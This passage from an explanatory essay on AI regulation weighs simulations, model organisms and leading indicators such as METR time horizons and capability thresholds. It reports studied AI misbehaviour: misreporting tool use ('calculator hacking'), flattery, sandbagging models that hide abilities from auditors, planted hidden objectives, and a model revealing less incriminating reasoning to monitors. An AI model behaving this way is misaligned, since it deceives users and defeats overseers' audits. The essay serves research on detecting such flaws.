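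However, four out of 88 is a misleadingly low rate. Counting only the real risks, the unsettled cases and the false positives leaves 64 cases. If half of the unsettled ones eventually prove harmless, 20 of the 64, or 31%, will have been false alarms (assuming regulators acted in all of them).

The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. An opinion piece published by Cambridge Network criticizes it for counting a scare as a false positive only if preventive action followed. For example, a mistaken fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner did not count this scare because regulators kept recommending the vaccine. Rules that respond far too strongly to a real risk don't count either. Hansen and Tickner classify acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests,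 but that damage doesn't show how much governments should have spent on preventing it.

Acting on a warning can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In 1976, twelve American soldiers caught a new strain of flu that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. No pandemic followed, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated and reports had linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease.

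But the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States $3.9 billion. Assuming vaccination would have prevented all the costs of another such pandemic, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the chance of one was above 3.5%. This calculation leaves out the vaccine's side effects, which nobody had predicted. One adviser had suggested instead making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Supporters of the programme feared that distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

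### Were the cases chosen with hindsight?

To find out how often warnings prove correct, researchers would ideally list them before knowing the outcomes and then check every one. Allan Mazur came closer to this than the European Environment Agency did. According to a review of his book *True Warnings and False Alarms* in the magazine *Resources*, Mazur re-examined 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, taken from a collection that Edward Lawless published in 1977, when many of the outcomes were still uncertain. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken.

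So 58% of the warnings were valid. If the 31 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 41% and 74%. They were not quite random, because Lawless chose 45 cases for detailed study from more than 200 without following a strict rule, and all of them had attracted public attention. Still, Mazur's result suggests that false alarms are much more common than four in 88, and that real dangers are common too.

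The right response to such odds depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 18 valid warnings for every 13 mistaken ones, acting on all of them is worthwhile if the precautions work and an unnecessary precaution does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as an ignored danger. A labelling rule would usually pass this test, but a ban on a very useful technology might not.

Regulators don't have to treat every warning alike. Mazur found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often valid than those from government agents or campaign groups. Warnings that appeared alone were also more reliable than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of media attention a warning received made no difference to its reliability.

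These markers are hard to apply to AI. Many AI warnings come from respected researchers, but they also come amid constant news about AI dangers. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, was neither working at a research institution nor writing at a quiet time. More importantly, the historical cases mostly concern chemicals, medicines and radiation, which don't gain new abilities every few months as AI does. The historical record is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but it can't establish how likely a particular warning about AI is to be correct.

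### What each side has to assume

The case for restricting a use of AI early and the case for regulating it later depend on different answers to three questions:

| Question | Case for early restriction | Case for later regulation |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does harm arrive? | Serious harm could spread before anyone can respond, or build up unnoticed | Harm becomes visible while it is still limited |
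| What can people undo? | Withdrawing the AI would be difficult, but governments can relax a rule | Developers can withdraw the AI, but a bad rule would last |
| Where does evidence come from? | Tests or limited use can supply it | Widespread use is necessary, and someone will collect and share the results |

Even when harm develops slowly, later regulation is safe only if people detect the harm soon after it begins. Asbestos usually takes decades to cause disease, which gave governments plenty of time to act but also made the danger easier to ignore.

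Both economic models let governments adjust their policies as they learn. In practice, rules can outlive the reasons for them, as Bengio and colleagues warn, because companies and officials adapt to rules much as they adapt to technologies. But some rules are easier to change than others. The United States has changed its chip export controls several times since 2022, and the European Union postponed its high-risk AI rules before they applied.

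The answer also depends on how AI is used. When an update made ChatGPT flatter people in April 2025, users noticed almost immediately and OpenAI started withdrawing the update within three days. For that kind of fault, regulators could reasonably let developers release first and correct later. They have much less reason to do so for an open-weight model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody could recall the model and the first clear evidence from use might be an attack.

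AI hiring tools fall between these cases. An employer can stop using a biased tool, although this won't compensate the people already rejected. Widespread use produces plenty of data, but a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell from it whether the tool is biased. Regulators could therefore allow such tools while requiring employers to keep records of hiring decisions and let independent researchers examine them.

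## Can simulation replace waiting?

Hiring records give regulators evidence only after employers have used the tools. A simulation can produce results much earlier, since a computer can run ten years of an imaginary market in minutes. How much to trust those results depends on what the simulation is for.

Some simulations train people to make decisions. To validate one, researchers must show that people who practised on it later decide better in their real work. Other simulations predict what a system will do, and researchers can check them against what happens. A simulation can do one of these well and the other poorly. The beer game is a crude model of a real brewery, yet it might teach a manager to count pending orders. An official might learn nothing about the causes of AI incidents from an accurate forecast of next year's. Alignment researchers also experiment on AI models with a deliberate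 flaw, which are useful stand-ins only if they resemble the models people worry about.

### Management flight simulators

A management flight simulator is a computer model of a business or market on which managers can practise, much as pilots do. The player makes a decision, the program calculates the results for the next month or year, and the player decides again. Sterman's investment game works this way. Players can work through decades in an afternoon, and their mistakes do no real harm. They can also restart from the same point and try something else, which gives them a counterfactual that real managers never have.

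*Building Cognitive Feedback into a Microworld Learning Environment* (Langley, 1995) tested whether explanations help people learn more from such practice. Sixty-four management students in London ran a group of oil producers in six games, each covering 25 simulated years. One group saw only its results. During the first three games, the other groups could also open screens that explained how the market worked, how to decide on new capacity, or both.

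The groups with explanations did better in those three games. Once the explanations stopped, their scores levelled off or fell slightly while the first group kept improving, and by the sixth game all the groups were about level. Among students who had seen only how the market worked, the share who beat a benchmark fell from 56% in the third and fourth games to 35% in the sixth, but with about 16 students in each group, that is a difference of roughly three people. The explanations may have saved time, since students who had seen both kinds finished the last game in about 12 minutes and those who had seen neither took about 20.

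Langley called the oil model valid because Shell's planners had helped build it and the company had used it in training. That makes the model plausible, but Langley did not compare it with how the oil market later behaved, or examine whether the students' skills would carry over to a real job.

Later research has mostly left that question open too. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 32 studies, published between 2010 and 2024, of people learning from system dynamics models. In 27 of them, researchers treated learning as better understanding, which they might measure by comparing a person's diagram of causes and effects with an expert's. Only eight studies measured how well people made decisions, all in the laboratory. So none of the 32 shows that a simulator improved decisions in a real organisation.

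Measuring understanding is not enough, because O'Neill and colleagues cite an earlier review that found understanding and good decisions could not be inferred from each other. A player can score higher by learning how one game works, as the students launching products did. However, one study in the review found that people with more accurate ideas of cause and effect made better decisions, and that they needed to understand only the most important relationships. A short course might therefore be enough to teach an official something useful about delay.

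Nobody knows how long such a lesson would last, because most of the studies tested people within minutes or hours. A single researcher classified the studies, so some of the counts are debatable, but reclassifying a few would do little to fill the gap in field evidence. Simulators may well improve real decisions, and researchers could test this by training some of an agency's staff a year before the rest and comparing the two groups' work during that year.

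### Tabletop exercises

Officials and companies can also rehearse an AI crisis in a tabletop exercise, talking through an imagined emergency while a facilitator tells them what happens next. They might hear that someone has stolen a model, decide whom to warn, and then learn that the thief has published it.

Cybersecurity specialists run similar exercises, and research on them shows how easily organisers can measure the wrong thing. According to *From Paper to Platform* (2024), organisers were collecting participants' opinions of the exercise and its usefulness, but not data on what they had learned. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024) reviewed the literature and found only three papers that dealt with assessing participants. *AgentBnB* (2025) describes an exercise run with the help of a language model, in which four volunteers played for about an hour and then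 reported what they thought they had learned. People who have just been through an exciting simulated crisis may report learning a lot whether or not they would handle a real one better.

An exercise can be useful even without a measured effect on the participants. If nobody in the room knows who has the authority to withdraw a dangerous model, the organisers have found a real gap and can start closing it the next day, which could speed up the decision in a real emergency. But the exercise cannot show whether withdrawing the model would limit the harm, because the facilitator decides what happens next.

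### Replaying conversations with a new model

Predictive simulations are easier to check. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which estimates how often a new model will misbehave before anyone outside the company uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove information that identifies the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
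2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Have another AI model grade the replies according to fixed instructions. The share of replies that show each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results.

If 20 of 100,000 replayed replies contain hateful content, for instance, the forecast is that 20 in every 100,000 real replies will.

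Developers usually test models on invented or unusually difficult prompts. These can show that a model is capable of misbehaving, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. Replayed conversations contain easy and difficult requests in the proportions that people send. They also rarely look like tests. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations.

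### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, first testing whether it could predict if a type of forbidden content would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that caused trouble in the past, got seven right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got all four cases right and the existing test got two. Three of the existing test's six errors concerned extremist content. None of the models produced any in response to the test's prompts, so the test could not predict a direction.

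Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, but some forecasts were much further off. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements about using tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
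| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the step as a search. The forecast was that it would almost disappear, but its rate tripled, reaching 21 times the predicted rate.

The hardest baseline to beat was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. The scoring gives common behaviours the most weight, so the average depends heavily on a few categories. Leaving out fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while leaving out false statements about tools would have increased the lead of GPT-5.2's rates.

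The simulation came closer than an assumption of no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. Assuming no change works well when rates change little. Developers most need to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before the release which rates will change that much, so developers cannot reserve the simulation for those cases.

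The timing of the forecasts also matters. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered a new set before looking at the real rates. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in their figures, both of which had favoured their method.

| Forecasts | Closer than the existing test | p | Closer than unchanged rates | p |
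|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| Revised after release, real rates unseen | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| With errors corrected | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Here p is the probability of an average score at least this good if the simulation were no more accurate than the alternative. The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either alternative. The corrected forecasts beat the existing test by a modest margin, but Williams and colleagues say this should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

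To find the source of the errors, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4. Any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real service, because what people were asking had not changed. These differences caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect a technical difference in how the simulation generated replies, which they have since removed. If they are right, forecasts for later models should be noticeably better.

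Simulating coding agents is more complicated, because an agent searches files, runs programs and makes changes. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses a second AI model to simulate the responses from files and programs. When this model had access to the original files and records of earlier responses, a GPT-5.4-based judge could no longer tell simulated work from real work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%.

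OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a later use of the method, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published this the day it released Astra, so it could not yet compare the simulation with public use. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the graders relied on that reasoning, some of the fall in flags may reflect misbehaviour they missed.

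### Effects that build up over years

Williams and colleagues checked their GPT-5.4 forecasts against conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. The simulation therefore replaces a wait of a few weeks, but avoiding even that wait can be very valuable. For example, the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update was visible in single replies, so a replay with a suitable grader would probably have revealed it before any user saw it.

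The replay can't show slower effects, such as whether users come back the next day, trust the model a little more or stop asking friends for advice, because it stops after one reply that no user ever reads. In preliminary experiments, the researchers simulated several turns of conversation, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts. Even a long simulated conversation would not show how a year of using the model affects someone. The replay also leaves out how a model's answers change what people ask next, a feedback loop like the one in Sterman's investment game.

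A grader can count replies that encourage emotional reliance on a chatbot (a flow), but the number of people who are reliant at any time (a stock) also depends on how long reliance lasts. If 1,000 people become reliant each month and recover after one month on average, the total will settle at about 1,000. If recovery takes two years on average, it will climb to about 24,000. A replay would give the same forecast in both cases, so researchers would have to follow people over time to learn which was true.

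Old conversations also become less representative. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the simulation with public conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 to find out whether researchers outside OpenAI could use the method. For ordinary chat, the forecasts were still informative two to three years later. But for six types of misbehaviour involving longer tasks and tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Early chatbot users rarely gave a model such tasks, so the old conversations contain few situations where these failures could occur. Conversations from 2026 may be just as poor a guide to what people start doing with AI in 2029.

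The method also misses very rare failures. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling a billion messages a day would have 5,000 failures a day. OpenAI therefore still uses tests that deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour, although these can't show how often it will occur.

### Models with planted flaws

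A replay can also miss a flaw that a model conceals. To learn how well auditors catch such flaws, researchers plant them in models known as model organisms. Because the researchers know which flaw they planted, they can tell an auditor within days whether the audit succeeded. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers often lack the right answer for flaws that arise naturally.

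In an auditing game, one team plants flaws and another looks for them. The results so far are mixed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which teams identified a model's hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the system that graded its answers during training.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute organised. The searchers received five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. The other three were harmless, but the opposing team had given them odd habits to make them look suspicious. After up to 160 hours, the searchers had classified one model correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would get three or more right half the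 time. This search failed, but five models are too few to estimate how often such searches succeed.

Automated auditors allow much larger tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 flaws, including flattery and secret political loyalties, across 56 models and trained the models not to confess them. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It found the flaw in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and in 58% with the best additional tool. The scoring was generous, since the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the agent ran on a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

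Several tools that produced useful clues when tested separately did not help the agent find more flaws. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, and sometimes it could not tell the clues from noise or work out what they meant. A developer who judged an auditing tool only by its scores in separate tests could therefore badly overestimate what it would add to a real audit.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

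The success rate in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the flaw was planted. *AuditBench* trained half of the models on documents that described the flaw and half on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of attempts on models trained on documents. The overall rate was 58%, which implies about 31% for models trained on conversations. It is unclear which rate would apply to a flaw that arose naturally.

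Szablewski and colleagues studied this more closely with three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they trained several versions of a small model and tried to make them all show it about equally often. Some versions learned the quirk after their normal training, which is how researchers usually plant flaws. Others learned it from examples mixed into part of that training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. These more realistic versions were often harder to diagnose.

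The quirk was even harder to find when a clean model had learned it from a flawed model's answers. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words identified the quirk in 41% of tests on directly trained models, but in only 16% of tests on models that learned it from another model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that success on current model organisms is weak evidence that a tool would work on real flaws.

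Artificial flaws can be too easy to find, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a flaw crudely can also make it harder to find. Researchers therefore can't treat every success rate on artificial flaws as an upper limit. The study examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when answering yes-or-no questions. The training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again with a gentler method, which repaired much of the damage. One tool for reading a model's internal activity then tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most.

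They recommend three checks on any model organism. The flaw should appear when it is supposed to, the model should keep its general abilities, and neither its answers nor its internal activity should contain obvious traces of the extra training. A model that passes resembles an ordinary model with a flaw added. But the checks compare it with the same model before the extra training, so they cannot show that the flaw resembles one that would develop naturally.

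Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A naturally deceptive model that decided to hide its abilities through its own reasoning might reveal this in that reasoning. It might also detect the audit and adapt, which would make it harder to catch than any of their models.

Flaws that arose naturally and later came to light offer a more direct test. One is calculator hacking, which appeared in GPT-5.1 without anyone planting it. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before the release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. Auditors could repeat the test on other old models with documented flaws, if neither they nor their AI tools had already read about those flaws. Even then, the test would cover only flaws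 that somebody had noticed, which are probably easier to find than the rest.

### How a simulation repeats its builder's mistakes

A simulation can reveal consequences that its builder did not foresee, but only those that follow from the builder's assumptions. Suppose a safety agency trains its managers on a simulator in which staffing figures are six months old, when the real figures are three years old. The managers practise until they find the fastest rate of hiring that never overshoots. By the formula for correcting an old error, that rate is 0.37/0.5, or about 74% of the reported shortage per year.

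At the real agency, this rate times the delay is 0.74 × 3 = 2.2, which is above the limit of 1.57, so the swings between too few inspectors and too many will keep growing. The managers who learned most from the simulator will do the most damage, and more practice would only make them more confident, because every simulated result depends on the same wrong delay.

Mistakes about causes are just as hard to notice from within a simulation. Suppose AI incidents fall from 100 to 80 in the year after a government introduces inspections. In one simulation the inspections cause the whole fall, and in another safer models do. Both reproduce the fall exactly, but doubling the inspections might reduce incidents to 60 in the first and would achieve nothing in the second. An official who practised on the first would learn that inspections work, whether or not they do.

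A held-out test can expose some of these errors. The builder sets some data aside and then compares it with the simulation's predictions. To separate the two explanations for the fall in incidents, the data would have to include a place or period where inspections changed but the models did not. If inspections and models always improved together, both simulations would pass the test.

The data must also cover enough time. Two years of data can't distinguish a simulation in which a chatbot is harmless from one in which it harms people only after three years of use. Builders can sometimes use historical data instead of waiting, for example by fitting a model of the oil market to data up to 1990 and comparing its predictions for the following decade with what happened. This is much harder for AI because few of today's systems or uses existed even five years ago.

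A simulation may also eventually pass a held-out test by luck if its builder adjusts it after each failure and retests it on the same data. With 20 worthless versions that each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. OpenAI's researchers avoided this problem when they revised their forecasts in April without looking at the real rates.

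For a training simulator, the equivalent is to give players a system they have not practised on. Langley changed the demand for oil and the behaviour of rival producers from game to game, but kept the market's structure the same. A stricter test would also have changed the delays, to find out whether the students had learned to look for delays or had only got used to one particular delay.

When nobody knows the true delay, a builder can at least run the simulation with several possible delays. If the safety agency corrects 12% of the reported shortage per year, it will not overshoot, whether its figures are six months or three years old. But if they are only six months old, almost 60% of the shortage will remain after four years, whereas the faster policy would have nearly eliminated it by then. The agency can then decide whether to accept the slower correction or first find out how old its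 figures are.

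## Can leading indicators stand in for later outcomes?

An agency that can neither wait for an outcome nor simulate it reliably can watch a leading indicator, a proxy that changes early enough to warn of that outcome. For decades, doctors have used such proxies, which they call surrogate endpoints, to stand in for later outcomes such as death. Blood pressure is one of the best. A drug can lower it within weeks, and long trials of several kinds of drug have shown that lowering it prevents strokes years later.

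### Extra heartbeats and deaths

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats, and those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation. The investigators first gave patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra beats it had suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo.

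Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the deaths over an average of ten months:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra beats but more than doubled the death rate. Doctors could hardly have learned of the harm from their own patients. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.7 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.7 with them, and each death would look like the result of heart disease.

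### What a surrogate has to capture

In 1989, the year the investigators stopped giving these two drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a test for surrogates in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Once we know the value of a patient's surrogate measure, knowing which treatment they received should not help us predict the outcome any better. If that holds, the surrogate captures the whole effect of the treatment, including any harm.

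A strong correlation between a surrogate and an outcome isn't enough to justify substituting one for the other, because a treatment can affect the outcome by another route. Patients with fewer extra heartbeats were less likely to die, but the drugs used to suppress them could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, and a count of extra beats did not capture that risk.

To check Prentice's condition, researchers need trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome, so they must wait for the outcome at least once. They can then reuse the surrogate for similar treatments, but a new type of treatment may cause harm in a new way. For example, lowering LDL cholesterol with statins prevents heart attacks. Torcetrapib, a different type of drug, lowered LDL by about 25% and raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by 72%. But in a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 died on torcetrapib compared with 59 without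 it (Barter et al., 2007). The drug also raised blood pressure, which may explain part of the harm.

### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

American regulators can approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours or delays their growth, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) examined 54 approvals from 2008 to 2012, of which 36 relied on such surrogate measures. After a median follow-up of 4.4 years, trials had shown longer survival for five of the 36 and no improvement for 18. The effect was still unknown for the other 13.

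Some of the 18 may still help patients. Trials can miss a survival benefit if patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their tumours grow, and a drug can relieve symptoms without lengthening life. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) therefore counted improvements in quality of life as well as survival when they studied "accelerated approvals", which require the company to confirm the benefit later. Of 46 such approvals with more than five years of follow-up, 20 had led to a confirmed benefit. Yet regulators had converted 29 into regular approvals, at least nine of them without evidence that patients lived longer or better.

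Regulators who adopt an indicator until better evidence arrives can end up never requiring anything else. The same could happen with AI, where better evidence may take longer to arrive.

### The surrogate index

One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a single prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The older one contains early measures S, background characteristics X and the final outcome Y. The newer one comes from an experiment that is too recent for anyone to know Y. The older data supply the index, which is the average outcome for cases with given early measures and characteristics:

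h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

The estimated long-term effect of the treatment is the average of h in the treated group minus its average in the untreated group.

Athey and colleagues tested whether early outcomes could stand in for later ones in a Californian job-training experiment. They could have estimated the programme's effect on employment over nine years using only people's employment in the first year and a half.

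For an AI example with invented numbers, imagine that a government randomly chooses half of several thousand AI products for compulsory security testing. Six months later, 80% of those products pass an independent audit, compared with 50% of the rest. In older data, 2% of the products that passed this audit had a serious breach within five years, compared with 10% of those that failed. The predicted breach rates are

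with the testing rule: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

without it: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%

So the government can estimate after six months that the rule will prevent 2.4 breaches per 100 products over five years. Besides random assignment, the estimate rests on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that the rule affects breaches only through the audit results, much like Prentice's condition. Comparability means that an audit result predicts breaches as well for the new products as it did for the old ones. Both can fail:

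| What is really happening | Breaches with the rule | Breaches without it | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both assumptions hold | 3.6% | 6.0% | −2.4 points |
| Half of the extra passes are cosmetic | 4.8% | 6.0% | −1.2 points |
| All of the extra passes are cosmetic | 6.0% | 6.0% | None |
| In new products, passing lowers the risk only to 6% | 6.8% | 8.0% | −1.2 points |

Here, a cosmetic pass means a company has learned to satisfy the auditor without making its product safer. The audit results after six months are the same in all four rows, so we can't tell from them which row is true.

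Using more early measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each measure can capture another route to the outcome. It does less for comparability, which is the greater worry with AI. The older data might describe chatbots that only answered questions, while the new products are agents that can open files and spend money. An audit designed for chatbots may miss the ways agents fail. Researchers would have to follow agents for five years to learn how their early measures relate to later outcomes, and by then companies would probably be selling different products.

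### METR's time horizons

Perhaps the best-known leading indicator in AI is the time horizon. METR defines the 50% horizon, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as the length of task at which it predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the AI takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, then fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

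P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the task's length, h the 50% horizon, and b how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

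The trend is more robust than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier METR data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that equals about four months of progress.

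Equal multiples of an AI's time horizon don't represent equal improvements in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule triggered by a tenfold increase would respond to different amounts of progress at different times.

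### From time horizons to harm

A time horizon can serve as a surrogate for harm only if it predicts what AI can do outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index with records of work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from converting index scores into horizons. But OpenAI itself estimated that in October 2026, when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% of them without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours for this kind of work, far below 27 hours.

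One likely reason is that companies can train models most easily on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked this way. METR's latest update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

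The step from ability to harm is less certain still, partly because it depends on how many attempts someone gets. If a model has a 27-hour horizon and b is 1, it will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A hospital that needs reliable work should look at the 16-minute figure, but a criminal may accept much less reliability. The model would succeed 9% of the time on a 270-hour task, so someone who could make 20 independent attempts would have an 85% chance of at least one success. This calculation extrapolates the curve well beyond most of the tasks METR can test, but it shows that the same horizon can mean very different levels of danger.

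Harm also depends on who has access to a model, what safeguards it has and whether it tends to misbehave, none of which a horizon measures. Researchers cannot use past disasters to estimate the link between horizons and harm, whereas cardiologists could use past deaths. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) lists understanding how benchmark scores relate to real-world capabilities as one of its aims, so even that earlier link was still a research question. METR's pilot on a fixed research task comes closer to measuring real work, but it covers only one task.

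Time horizons are still useful to regulators because they show, in a measure people can understand, that AI abilities have grown quickly. They indicate what AI may soon be able to do, but only indirectly how much damage it will cause.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies have tried to turn indicators like these into commitments by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has promised to take stronger precautions. A threshold works as a leading indicator because the company is supposed to act once a model can do something dangerous, before anyone uses that ability.

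Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which the company can meet by either observing the speed-up or expecting it. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its sale of shares. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current models.

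There is a good argument for including expectations. If the pace of progress doubles, a company that needs a year to prepare its safeguards has to start when a dangerous model is two years away at the old pace. Waiting until the speed-up is obvious would use up some of that year. But outsiders can check observations more easily than expectations.

Outsiders have struggled to check even the observations. Five days before Anthropic's announcement, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on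 trust. METR's estimate of a real speed-up and Anthropic's reliance on expectations may be compatible, since METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks.

Indicators that a company gathers from its own staff can be weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used a model, which METR criticised for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their task times by 20%, when it had lengthened them.

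Companies also define what they measure differently. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. Google may simply have been progressing differently from Anthropic. But a regulator who wanted one rule for both companies would first have to decide whether it should apply to faster progress on well-specified tasks, the automation of particular jobs, or the whole research process.

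### Goodhart's law

Thresholds have another weakness, because the people who must act on an indicator often have some control over it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical relationship tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more simply, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

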